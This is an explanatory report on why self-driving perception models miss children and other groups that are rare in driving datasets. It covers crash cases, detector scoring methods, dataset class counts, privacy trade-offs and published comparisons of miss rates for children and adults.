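# Rare but morally weighty categories in perception models: children and other groups missing from training data

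## Perception models, rare categories and grave errors

A perception model is a computer program that judges what is present from sensor data, such as camera images, sound or lidar scans. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and produces a cloud of 3D points. Self-driving cars use perception models to find other road users, and similar models help doctors read X-rays and phones transcribe speech. The models learn from examples that people have collected and labelled. These collections include plenty of some things, such as cars and adults, but tend to include few children, wheelchair users or road workers, whom an error can hurt badly.

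On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo car with nobody aboard struck a nine-year-old who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and was crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Waymo said its technology detected the child as soon as she began to emerge, and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, this left the car with about an eighth of its original energy. Waymo reported minor injuries.

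Five days later NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation. According to its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency aimed to find out whether the car exercised appropriate caution, given the nearby school, the time of day and the young pedestrians around. Evidence that the car detected the child would not be enough to answer that, because a car can detect a child and still drive as though she were an adult who will wait at the kerb.

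Having few training examples could hurt performance at either step. In nuScenes, a public driving dataset, the most common class has 1,670 times as many labels as the least common, according to *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion* (Ma, Peri and colleagues, 2023). The rare classes include "child".

### How a detector learns, and how developers score it

Most of the driving research concerns detectors, which are perception models that draw a box around each object and give it a class and a confidence score. To train a detector, people first draw boxes on images by hand. The detector then produces its own boxes, a formula called the loss measures how far they are from the hand-drawn ones, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss. This process repeats with a new batch of images each round. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks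 for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained 44 pedestrian detectors this way, starting from networks that had already learned to classify ordinary photographs. They ran up to 50,000 rounds with eight images per batch, and from each run they kept the version with the best overall score on separate validation images.

A rare group has little influence on either the training of a detector or the choice of its final version. The training loss adds up errors over all the examples, so if one bounding box in a hundred contains a child, only a small part of the correction comes from children (somewhat more than a hundredth if the detector does badly on them, because larger errors count for more). Developers then choose the final version by a single score for all pedestrians together.

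To score a detector, developers first need a rule for when one of its boxes counts as having found something. The usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area that both boxes share ÷ area that the two boxes cover together

In the common protocol, which *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) describes, a detection matches a hand-drawn box if their intersection over union (IoU) exceeds 50%. A hand-drawn box without a match is a miss, and a detection without a match is a false alarm. An error of a given number of pixels lowers the IoU more for small figures. Suppose the detector's box has the right size but sits seven pixels too far to one side. For a person 40 pixels wide, the IoU is 33/47, about 0.70, and the person counts as found. For a person 20 pixels wide, it is 13/27, about 0.48, and the same error produces both a miss and a false alarm.

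The miss rate is the share of real objects that the detector fails to find:

miss rate = misses ÷ (correct detections + misses)

A detector's miss rate depends heavily on the confidence threshold, the score below which developers discard a box, so a miss rate quoted without its threshold is not very informative. A lower threshold tends to give fewer misses and more false alarms, as *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) explains for its own benchmark. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in European street scenes. One of them, ALFNet, missed 7% of the pedestrians with no threshold, 34% at a threshold of 0.25 and 61% at 0.75. Another, Cascade R-CNN, missed 1% with no threshold and 11% at 0.75.

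Researchers in pedestrian detection avoid this problem by reporting misses together with false alarms per image. A popular summary, the log-average miss rate, is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine levels of false alarms, from one per hundred images to one per image. The result depends heavily on which pedestrians the test includes. The "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, a standard test set, leaves out anyone under 50 pixels tall or less than 65% visible. The best of ten published detectors that Feifel and colleagues list had a log-average miss rate of 8.7% on that subset and 32.6% on the less visible pedestrians, a group that would at first include a child stepping out from behind an SUV.

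Feifel and colleagues object that the standard subset can leave out people directly in front of the car, where a miss matters most. They propose scoring a "foreground" zone separately, with its edge set by braking distance. At 30 km/h, they allow 12 metres for braking on a surface with poor grip, 4 metres for the distance the car covers while the computer works, and 6 metres for margin and the car's own length, for a total of 22 metres. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall is about 190 pixels tall in the image at that distance, so they count every clearly visible box at least 190 pixels tall as foreground. But a child 1.2 metres tall is only about 134 pixels tall at 22 metres and reaches 190 at about 15.5 metres. Between those distances, this safety-based metric counts the child as background because its threshold assumes an adult's height.

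False alarms matter too, because a car that brakes for nothing endangers whoever is behind it. Feifel and colleagues describe "ghost detections", boxes unconnected to any pedestrian, as more disruptive than an extra box around a real person.

Average precision (AP) combines misses and false alarms into one score for one class. The evaluator ranks the detector's boxes by confidence and, at each step down the list, records precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far, which is one minus the miss rate). AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose a test set contains two children and the detector labels three boxes "child": a correct one at confidence 0.9, a bollard at 0.6 and a correct one at 0.4. Precision is 1 when the first child is found and 2/3 when the second is found, and the simplest version of AP is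 the mean of these, 0.83. If the bollard had scored 0.95 and ranked first, AP would have dropped to 0.58, although both children would still have been found. The mean of AP over all classes is mAP. 3D work uses a different matching rule. Ma and colleagues count a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre, and average the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

### Rarity is one thing and moral weight another

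A rare category is a class or subgroup with few examples in the data. A morally weighty category is one where an error is likely to cause grave harm or to wrong someone with a strong claim to protection. Each can occur without the other, though people often conflate them.

| | Common in driving data | Rare in driving data |
|---|---|---|
| Morally weighty | Adult pedestrian | Child |
| Less weighty | Traffic cone | Road debris |

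Debris is hard to place in the table because a plastic bag is harmless and a ladder on a motorway is not. Moral weight depends on the error and the setting in which it occurs, while the table records only what is typical. The table includes adults to show that a common group can matter as much as any other. They need less special effort because the data already contain so many of them. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, notes that many ethical theories would give children more protection than other pedestrians. That claim needs its own argument, but much can be concluded without it.

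### Expected harm

A simple formula connects the two ideas:

expected harm to a group = number of encounters × chance of an error that matters × severity

All numbers in the following table are invented. Severity is relative to a typical grave error involving an adult, which counts as 1.

| Group | Encounters | Chance of an error that matters | Expected errors | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
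| Adults | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Children | 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Traffic cones | 2,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Road debris | 20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.05 | 1 |

A developer who only counted errors would work on the cones, which account for 200 of the 235, even though the 2% of errors that involve children cause more than half of the harm.

Which group ranks higher depends on the severity assigned to each error. With a severity of 1 for everybody, children would come to 5 and adults to 10, and children would rank higher only if an error involving a child counted for more than twice as much as one involving an adult. In a single encounter, however, each child in the example faces ten times an adult's chance of a serious error, whatever severity anyone chooses. A critic who rejects extra weight for children can therefore still object to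 the gap, on the ground that each person on the road is owed similar protection.

The middle factor is the hardest to measure, and a miss rate is only a stand-in for it. Brandão treats the miss rate as an intuitive indicator of safety risk, but also points out that a moving car records the same pedestrian in many images as it approaches. Misses tend to repeat across these images, because a detector that misses a child crouching behind a parked car in one image is likely to miss her in the next. If misses were independent, a detector that missed a child in 20% of images would miss her in ten images running about once in ten million times. The true chance lies between that figure and 20%, and it also depends on the other sensors and on the software that tracks objects and plans the car's path.

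### Missed, misclassified, unlabelled

A detector may miss an object from a rare category, or find it but give it the wrong class. The data may also have no label for the category, so nobody can tell how well the detector does on it.

For braking, the most serious error is missing an object. If the model draws no box around the object, or the box's confidence falls below the threshold, the planning software has nothing to brake for unless another sensor detects the object. Assigning the wrong class is less serious, provided the software brakes for any solid object in the vehicle's path. Ma and colleagues therefore argue that mistaking a child for an adult is better than missing the child.

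An object's class matters a great deal for predicting its behaviour. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's reconstruction from the car's data, the system never classed her as a pedestrian. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classed her as a vehicle. Using lidar, it then classed her as "other", then as "vehicle", switched between the two several times, and then classed her as "bicycle", "other" and "bicycle" again.

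Each switch made the woman's path harder to predict, because Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object. It treated anything classed as "other" as stationary. Once it had some history for a vehicle or bicycle, it predicted that the object would follow its traffic lane. None of these predictions had a woman walking across the road. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and could have stopped in a little over 40 metres within the limits Uber had set for automatic braking. The software did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. It then delayed braking for another second, because Uber had built in a delay for fear of false alarms.

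The crash had other causes besides the wrong class. The human operator was streaming a television show, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe. But the case shows that the harm from a wrong class depends on the software that uses it. Uber later changed the system to keep an object's history when its class changes, which reduces the harm from such errors but not how often they occur.

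Mistaking a child for an adult is a milder version of the same problem. The car will still brake once the child is in the road, but the error removes a reason for it to slow down beforehand. The robotaxi company Cruise appears to have had this problem. Gizmodo's *Cruise knew its robotaxis struggled to detect children* (2023), relaying reporting by The Intercept, reports that internal documents showed Cruise's cars had difficulty detecting children and would not drive more cautiously near them.

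Evaluators can't measure how well a detector finds a group that has no label. A detector with a single "pedestrian" class may find every wheelchair user it passes or hardly any, and its pedestrian score will be much the same if wheelchair users are few. Sometimes the label exists but the benchmark doesn't use it. The standard nuScenes benchmark, for example, merges children, police officers and construction workers with adults, who make up most of the merged class. In other cases someone has to add the label afterwards. Brandão labelled 589 pedestrian boxes from an older test set by hand as "child" or "adult", which let him see that most of the detectors he tested missed children more often than adults. Only about 41 of the boxes (7%) held children, so one extra miss would raise the children's miss rate by more than two percentage points.

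Labels of this kind also limit what anyone can measure. With an age tag on each real pedestrian, developers can calculate a separate miss rate for children, but they can't count false alarms separately. As Khoshkdahan and colleagues observe of subgroups in general, a false detection has no actual person behind it and so belongs to no group. To calculate an AP for children, developers need a detector with a "child" class. A car also needs such a detector, or some other cue such as a school zone, before it can slow down specifically for children.

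## How datasets come to lack children, wheelchair users and other rare groups

Three things keep groups such as children out of driving data. Recording cars encounter few of them, the people who label the data and design benchmarks merge them into broader classes or drop them, and privacy rules discourage collecting more data on them.

### Who is on the street when the cars drive

Brandão suggests two reasons why there are few children in the test set he labelled. Under-15s make up about 18% of the population of France, where the institute that made the set is based, so a random sample of people would contain few of them. Many are also in school during working hours.

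The choice of route also affects who appears in a dataset. For *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), the self-driving company nuTonomy drove two small electric cars through parts of Boston and Singapore and kept about 15 hours of driving. Over a fifth of the labelled moments come from One North, a research and business park in Singapore. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) explains that nuTonomy had run a self-driving taxi pilot there and wanted the dataset to reflect what its taxis encountered. Cars driving through a business park are unlikely to record many children.

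The team picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each by hand, favouring dense traffic, jaywalkers and rare classes such as ambulances and animals. But it could choose only from what the cars had recorded, and ambulances still ended up as the rarest class, with 49 labelled boxes.

How rare a class is depends on where and when someone records. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) note in *Argoverse 2*, the paper on a later dataset from the company Argo AI, that motorcycles and mopeds are 15 times as frequent in Miami as in Detroit. The number of children presumably varies at least as much between a business park in mid-morning and a street outside a primary school at closing time. If so, developers could record more children by changing their routes and hours.

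### What 2,066 boxes amount to

The nuScenes annotators used 23 classes, and seven of them cover people on foot or on small devices. The counts below come from a data card, *NuScenes Dataset*, which covers about 1.17 million of the dataset's 1.4 million boxes. Annotators labelled two moments per second, so each box represents half a second of one person or object. The third column uses this to convert the counts to time.

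| Label | Boxes | Total time in view | Class in the detection benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | 29 hours | Pedestrian |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | 76 minutes | Pedestrian |
| Child | 2,066 | 17 minutes | Pedestrian |
| Stroller | 1,072 | 9 minutes | None |
| Police officer | 727 | 6 minutes | Pedestrian |
| Wheelchair | 503 | 4 minutes | None |
| Personal mobility device (such as a skateboard) | 395 | 3 minutes | None |

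The data contains about 100 adult boxes for every child box. Bicycle racks, with 2,713 boxes, are more common than children, and traffic cones are 47 times as common as children.

The 2,066 child boxes show far fewer than 2,066 different children. A scene has about 40 labelled moments, so a child who stays in view throughout accounts for 40 boxes. As few as 52 children could account for all the child boxes, and 13 people for all the wheelchair boxes. The true numbers are surely higher, because most people pass out of view sooner, but a detector learns far less from 40 boxes of the same child than from one box each of 40 children.

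Children's boxes also tend to contain fewer lidar points. Dividing the card's lidar counts by its box counts gives an average of 4.7 points per child and 10.4 per adult. Distance and obstructions may explain part of the difference, but a smaller body also reflects fewer laser pulses. Fong and colleagues report that the nuScenes team discarded any box that contained no lidar or radar points. At the edge of the sensors' range, a child is therefore more likely than the adult beside her to go unlabeled, and a detector that misses an unlabeled child is not penalized in training or testing.

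Argo's annotators used a different cut-off, labelling only objects within five metres of the area where cars can drive. A child playing in a garden six metres from that area gets no bounding box until she moves closer, which makes it harder to train a model to detect children before they approach the road.

### How 23 classes became ten

The nuScenes detection benchmark scores ten classes. The supplement to *nuScenes* explains that some of the dataset's 23 classes had only a handful of labels, so the benchmark merges similar classes and removes those with fewer than 10,000 labels. "Child", "construction worker" and "police officer" each have fewer than 10,000, but they are similar enough to "adult" to be merged with it into "pedestrian". Children make up 0.9% of that merged class. Strollers, wheelchairs and personal mobility devices are marked "void", so the benchmark doesn't score them.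 The threshold doesn't explain every exclusion, since objects that people push or pull are also marked "void" despite having 24,605 labels.

Leaving out tiny classes is defensible. A test set with 15% of the wheelchair boxes would have about 75, possibly from as few as two people, and a score based on two people is mostly luck. But researchers also use benchmarks to decide what to work on. When a class is too small to score, they have little reason to improve their models on it or collect more examples, so the class stays small.

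Merging keeps children in the training data, so the detector still learns to draw boxes around them, although it can't label them as children. Sending a class to "void" can be worse than having no data. If a developer trains on the ten benchmark classes and does nothing about the rest, wheelchair users are missing from the list of correct answers. When the detector draws a box around one, the loss counts it as a false alarm, which teaches the detector to treat wheelchair users as background. A developer can prevent this by excluding those regions from the loss or by counting wheelchair users as pedestrians.

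nuScenes was meant to help rare classes. KITTI, an earlier German dataset from 2012, had a separate leaderboard for each class and level of difficulty, and Fong and colleagues complain that most papers compared results only on cars of medium difficulty. nuScenes instead ranks detectors by a single score that averages over classes, so bicycles count as much as cars in its mean average precision (mAP). But children make up only about 1% of one of the ten classes in that average. If they had their own class, they would count for one eleventh of it.

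### Class lists and imbalance ratios

Other datasets choose different classes to label. The class counts below come from Wilson and colleagues, except KITTI's eight labelled classes, which Caesar and colleagues list.

| Dataset | Classes labelled | Classes scored |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 8 | 3 |
| Waymo Open | 4 | 4 |
| nuScenes | 23 | 10 |
| Argoverse 2 | 30 | 26 |

Caesar and colleagues put the ratio between the most and least common class at 36 to 1 in KITTI and about 10,000 to 1 in nuScenes. These ratios don't show which dataset is more balanced, because KITTI has fewer and broader classes, and class counts can't reveal a shortage of children in a dataset without a "child" label. The nuScenes benchmark merges some of the dataset's classes and removes others, which leaves cars as the most common class, with 493,322 boxes, and bicycles as the least common, with 11,859. This lowers the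 ratio to 42 to 1, close to KITTI's, without adding any children or wheelchair users to the data.

The ratio of a dataset's largest class to its smallest depends heavily on the smallest class. Without the 49 ambulance boxes, the nuScenes ratio drops from about 10,000 to about 1,250, so the figure of 1,670 that Ma and colleagues give for the same dataset does not necessarily conflict with the larger one. The ratio of adults to children is more useful than any of these figures for judging how well a dataset represents children.

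Argoverse 2 comes closest to a remedy for some groups. Its creators observed that nobody could evaluate stroller and wheelchair detection on existing datasets, so they hand-picked scenes with under-represented objects until 26 classes had at least 6,000 boxes each. That minimum is 12 times the number of wheelchair boxes in nuScenes, but Argoverse 2 has labels for ten moments per second and nuScenes for only two. In viewing time, 6,000 boxes come to ten minutes, compared with four minutes of wheelchairs and nine of strollers in nuScenes. The guaranteed minimum is therefore a modest improvement for wheelchairs and almost none for strollers, although the real totals may be well above it.

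According to its documentation, Argoverse 2 identifies no groups by age, so it doesn't separate children from adults. Its predecessor, *Argoverse* (2019), has a class for strollers, defined as carts "meant to hold a baby or toddler", and defines a pedestrian as anyone who is not driving or riding in or on a vehicle. Under these definitions, a toddler has a distinctive label only while in a stroller, and a walking toddler is labeled as a pedestrian, just as an adult would be.

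### Privacy and consent

Consent rules probably had little to do with the shortage of children in these driving datasets. Argo asked nobody for consent, reasoning that people on public streets are an unavoidable part of driving data and that it had pixelated their faces. nuTonomy blurred faces too. Neither company had to treat a child on the pavement differently from an adult.

Privacy concerns removed some of the most useful images from nuImages, a companion set to nuScenes with 93,000 labelled photographs. The nuScenes team reviewed the 1,000 images with the largest pedestrian boxes and removed around 50 because the people were so close to the camera. Those images were a tiny share of the whole set but about 5% of the close-up views, which matter most for braking.

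Privacy concerns make it harder to collect images of children deliberately. Brandão warns that street images in which people's ages are recognisable raise privacy problems, and that some countries may restrict photographing children in particular. *Large image datasets* (2020) notes that Recital 38 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) says children "merit specific protection with regard to their personal data". The recital singles out marketing, profiling and online services aimed at children, so it doesn't forbid a street recording with a child in it. But a company that sends camera cars to schools to record children can still expect to be challenged.

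*Neglected Risks* (Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues, 2025) recounts a Human Rights Watch study of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion captioned web images that developers have used to train image generators. The organisation examined less than 0.0001% of the list, or fewer than 6,000 images, and reported 170 photographs of children from Brazil and 190 from Australia. Some captions or web addresses included the child's name, and many of the Brazilian pictures came with details of when and where they were taken. Web collections can thus contain many children and still be of little help for testing a detector on children. *Large image datasets* reports that ImageNet, a large set of labelled web photographs, has infants and children in at least 30 classes, including "crib", "seat belt" and "plastic bag".

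Caetano and colleagues propose to remove such pictures automatically. Their program runs each image through a model that answers questions about pictures, and discards the image if the model answers that it contains a child. They count anyone under 18 as a child and would rather remove too much than too little. A dataset cleaned this way would be safer for the children who had been in it but worse for training any model that has to recognise children.

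The filter is itself a perception model, and it can recognise children only because someone trained it on pictures of them. Caetano and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on models trained on potentially problematic data, and say they do not advocate training or deploying such models. Developers also need labelled pictures of minors to test whether a filter works, and *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) is a collection for such tests.

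### A fairness dataset for adults only

Even a dataset collected carefully and with consent can leave out children. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) presents FHIBE, a set of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Sony AI built it so that developers could check person detectors, face detectors and other models for bias. Participants gave informed consent, received at least the local minimum wage, and can withdraw their pictures at any time. They also had to be above the age of majority and able to enter into contracts, and their recorded ages run from 18 to 75. Sony painted over bystanders who had not consented, which would remove any child in the background.

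Some disabled people are missing as well. Hutiri and Hoag (2025) state in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* that Sony collected no data from adults whose disability or illness could significantly impair their ability to protect themselves from abuse. Other participants could choose to report a disability, but Sony publishes only the totals. This protects their privacy, but it also means that nobody can use the released labels to calculate a separate miss rate for disabled people.

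Results for adults are no substitute for testing models on children. Most of the detectors that Brandão tested missed children more often than adults. The age trend that Xiang and colleagues found among adults would suggest the opposite, since people aged 18 to 29 were more often among the groups that models handled best, and people over 50 among those they handled worst.

Collecting images with consent is also expensive. Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 images, about $10.75 each, and then rejected almost two thirds of them, including 5,855 with faulty consent or copyright forms. Each usable image therefore cost about $30, not counting about $450,000 in fixed costs. Even at $10.75 each, a million images would cost more than $10 million, and obtaining parental consent for children would presumably add to this.

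### Protecting pictures of children and protecting children from errors

Protecting children's privacy and improving how well detectors recognize children benefit different children. Strangers may identify or track a child whose picture is published. A detector's errors endanger children who were never photographed, and they would benefit if the training data included pictures of other children. It is hard to justify putting one child at risk to protect others when she is too young to consent.

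For driving, though, the conflict is milder than it looks, because a pedestrian detector needs to recognise small bodies in many postures at 20 metres but doesn't need their faces. The strictest version of Caetano and colleagues' question includes an instruction to disregard children who face away or whose faces are hidden, so the filter would keep those pictures. nuScenes already combines blurred faces with a "child" label. Xiang and colleagues point out that a tattoo or birthmark can still identify someone whose face is blurred, but five lidar points are too few to identify a child. Models that analyse faces can't avoid the conflict this way, because they need the part of the picture that identifies the child.

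Developers could also improve the method instead of the data, which Brandão thinks may be preferable given the legal barriers. For adults, Xiang and colleagues traced part of one gap in face matching to varied hairstyles, and similarly argue that developers could make models robust to hairstyle instead of collecting more pictures of a group that is already watched too much. For children, developers would need to make models robust to height and posture, and they would still need pictures of real children to test whether this worked.

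A test set can be far smaller than a training set, so it exposes fewer children. Sony's terms for FHIBE would be a reasonable starting point for a test set of children. They forbid training ordinary models on the images or trying to identify anyone, and they let participants withdraw. Parents would have to sign for their children, who might later disagree. Withdrawal would also be incomplete, because Sony can tell users to delete an image but acknowledges in its consent form that it can't undo what they have already built with it.

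## How often camera-based detectors miss children

Most published figures on how often pedestrian detectors miss children come from two studies: one by Brandão in 2019, and a larger one that researchers at King's College London and Peking University released in 2023 and revised in 2024. In both, detectors missed children more often than adults, by a few percentage points in the first study and about 20 in the second. Neither study shows how much of the gap comes from the shortage of children in training data.

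### Thirty-three methods and 41 children

Brandão rescored the output of 33 detection methods, which a public benchmark already held for the test set he labelled, once for children and once for adults. When he scored detection of children, neither missed adults nor inaccurate boxes around adults counted as mistakes. He used only pedestrians who were near the camera and at most partly hidden, to separate the effect of age from the effect of small boxes.

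Of the 33 methods, 27 missed children more often than adults, including all of the best 24 (those with miss rates below 30%). Across all the methods, the average gap was 4 percentage points, and the miss rate for children was 1.3 times the rate for adults. For the best 24, the gap was 7 points and the ratio was 1.4.

The agreement among methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all tested on the same 41 or so children. If a few of those children happened to be crouching or standing in bad light, most methods would miss the same ones, and 24 methods would agree for a reason that has little to do with children in general. A gap of 7 points amounts to about three children. Brandão's significance test (p = 0.043) doesn't solve this problem. It compares 33 scores for children with 33 for adults, so it shows that the methods did worse on these particular children, not that they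 would do worse on others. If a method's true miss rate for children were 20%, its measured rate on a sample of 41 could easily fall anywhere from 8% to 32%.

The methods are also old. Brandão lists only two of them as deep networks, the family today's detectors belong to. Those two had the widest gap of any type he lists, at 11 points, which was a reason to repeat the test on newer detectors.

### Eight detectors and 591 children

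The King's and Peking team took 8,311 street images from four existing test sets, three European and one American. Two people labelled each image independently and a third settled disagreements, which gave 19,524 adults and 591 children. The team ran four general object detectors and four pedestrian-only detectors on the images and scored them with the usual 50% overlap (IoU) rule. The table gives the revised results and the ratio calculated from them.

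| Detector | Type | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | General | 5.12% | 26.57% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | General | 5.24% | 26.06% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | General | 12.64% | 42.47% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | General | 14.36% | 44.33% | 30.0 | 3.1 |
| MGAN | Pedestrian | 33.58% | 46.53% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 36.62% | 53.47% | 16.9 | 1.5 |
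| CSP | Pedestrian | 37.74% | 50.42% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | Pedestrian | 44.69% | 61.25% | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Average | | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.1 | 1.8 |

Every detector missed children more often than adults. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and test set. With 591 children, the margin of error on each detector's miss rate for children is about 4 percentage points either way.

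The two detectors with the fewest misses have the largest ratios of child to adult miss rates. Faster R-CNN missed one adult in 19 but one child in four. Progress in pedestrian detection has evidently helped adults more, in relative terms. But a developer who chose a detector for its equal treatment of the two groups would pick CSP, which has the smallest gap and ratio but missed half the children, about twice as many as Faster R-CNN. Brandão ran into the same problem in 2019. The best method in his test, PCN, had one of the largest gaps but still found more of the children than the second-best method did. A ratio is useful for showing that something is wrong with a detector, but the children's miss rate is a better guide for choosing between detectors.

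The gap between the miss rates for children and adults was wider at night. By day the detectors missed an average of 41% of children and 19% of adults, a gap of 22.5 points. At night they missed 63% and 38%, a gap of 25.5 points. The ratio between the two rates fell from 2.2 to 1.7 because the adults' miss rate doubled. The published percentages fit a sample of only 71 children at night, which is too few to confirm that the gap widened by three points.

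The overall gap of 20.1 points is smaller than both the day gap and the night gap because about 26% of the adults are in night images, compared with only 12% of the children. Detectors miss a larger share of both groups at night, so night images raise the adults' overall miss rate more than the children's. If the children had the same mix of day and night images as the adults, the detectors would have missed about 47% of them, and the gap would have been about 23 points. The overall figure therefore slightly understates the gap between children and adults seen in the same light.

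There is little evidence on how rain affects the age gap. The average gap in rainy images was 21.6 points, almost the same as in dry weather. Three of the four pedestrian detectors no longer had a significant gap in rain, and the team suggested that rain might reduce the bias. But every rainy miss rate for children is a multiple of 5%, which suggests a sample of only 20, and with so few children even a large gap will often fail a significance test.

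### A skin-tone gap that the revision removed

The first version of the team's paper also reported a gap by skin tone, which received as much attention as the result on children. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) reported that detection was "just over 7.5%" more accurate for light-skinned people. Biometric Update's *Autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions* gave the gaps as 7.52% for skin tone and 19.67% for age, and The Next Web's *Autonomous cars worse at detecting children and dark-skinned pedestrians, study finds* (2023) included both groups in its headline.

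In the revised version, the detectors missed 30.15% of lighter-skinned pedestrians and 29.71% of darker-skinned ones, a gap of 0.44 points in the opposite direction from the original. Five of the eight detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, and three missed darker-skinned people more often. The university had also announced that bias against darker-skinned people grew in poor light, but in the revised night results the detectors again missed lighter-skinned people slightly more often. The age gap hardly changed, from 19.67 to 20.14 points. The 2023 pages still carry the old skin-tone result, which the researchers have withdrawn, so anyone who quotes those pages for the finding on children is likely to repeat it.

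An earlier study, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), seems to support the old figure under a strict overlap rule, but much less under a looser one. It tested eight publicly available models on American street images showing 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people, all with large boxes. When a detection needed 75% overlap, the mean average precision was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. When it needed only 50%, the figures were 92.0% and 91.4%.

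The gap therefore lies mostly in how tightly the boxes fit. A box of the right size can sit up to a third of the person's width to one side and still count under the 50% rule, but only a seventh under the 75% rule. A car would brake for either box, though a loose one might make it misjudge where the person is. The three researchers also warned that, with 100 darker-skinned people, their estimate for that group could be wrong by 17 points. They calculated that confirming a 5-point gap would require about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people.

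Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern labelled another 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people in the training part of the same dataset, 3,513 in all. The King's and Peking team almost certainly used these same people, because it has exactly 3,513 skin-tone labels and its revised percentages fit groups of those two sizes. It also used the 50% rule, under which both studies found a skin-tone gap close to zero, while the gap for children is 20 points.

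### Newer detectors

The newest of the eight detectors, YOLOX, dates from 2021, and research from 2025 and 2026 does little to update the figures. Khoshkdahan and colleagues included versions of YOLOv12, a 2025 detector, in the test of 194,909 pedestrians described earlier, but they grouped people by pose, not age. Their results are still a reason not to assume that newer models have closed the gap. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the larger YOLOv12 model missed 19% of all pedestrians, while the much older Cascade R-CNN, trained specifically on pedestrians, missed 6%.

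In *LTV-YOLO*, Jirjees, Ikram and colleagues (2026) explicitly focus on detecting children, using a small detector they built for thermal cameras, which record heat and so work in the dark. They collected about 10,000 thermal images in which half the pedestrians were children. Three existing YOLO models had mAP scores between 96% and 99% on two public thermal datasets, but only 83% to 85% on the new images, where the purpose-built detector scored 91%. The drop suggests that children are harder to detect in thermal images too, but the new images also included snowfall. Each score covers children and adults together, so readers can't calculate how many children any of the models missed.

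Other researchers now study what a car does after it detects someone. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests whether general-purpose language models, used as drivers, yield to some pedestrians more readily than to others. On unequal miss rates, it still cites Brandão's 2019 study.

The figures in the table are still the best available, but they describe detectors that researchers published years ago, so they aren't reliable estimates of the miss rates of cars on the road in 2026.

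### Is the cause size or scarcity?

Children are scarce in training data, but that may not explain the whole gap in detection between children and adults. In 2023 King's College London gave a similar explanation for a skin-tone gap, attributing it to the larger number of light-skinned people in training images. The explanation was plausible, but the skin-tone gap no longer appears in the revised results.

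Any of three differences between children and adults could make a detector miss children more often, even if it had trained on equal numbers of both. Children's bounding boxes contain fewer pixels. Children run, crouch and bend down more. Parked cars also hide more of their bodies. A bonnet one metre high covers about 60% of a 1.7-metre adult standing just behind it, but over 80% of a 1.2-metre child.

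The King's and Peking team favours size as the explanation for the gap. It plotted the bounding boxes of children and of pedestrians the detectors had missed, and both groups tended to be small. Size is therefore a likely cause, but the team didn't compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, so the plots can't show how much of the gap size explains. Brandão's gap, measured among pedestrians close to the camera, was much smaller, as one would expect if size mattered a great deal. He used different detectors and images, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

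The team randomly removed adults from the test images until only a fifth of them were left, and the gap stayed about the same. This rules out the imbalance between adults and children in the test set as the cause. It doesn't test the effect of the training data, because the detectors were already trained.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues come closer to controlling for size, although they compare poses rather than ages. At a threshold of 0.25, their eight detectors missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 points more often than people in a walking stance, and people with straight arms 4.9 points more often than people with a bent elbow. They missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only pedestrians more than 110 pixels tall, every gap kept its direction and none changed by more than 1.5 points.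 Body shape and posture evidently affect detection independently of size, so a child's posture might too.

The same method would be too coarse for comparing children with adults. Pose has little to do with height, so after a single cut at 110 pixels, the people in the two pose groups are similar in size. But children above the cut would still tend to be smaller than the adults above it.

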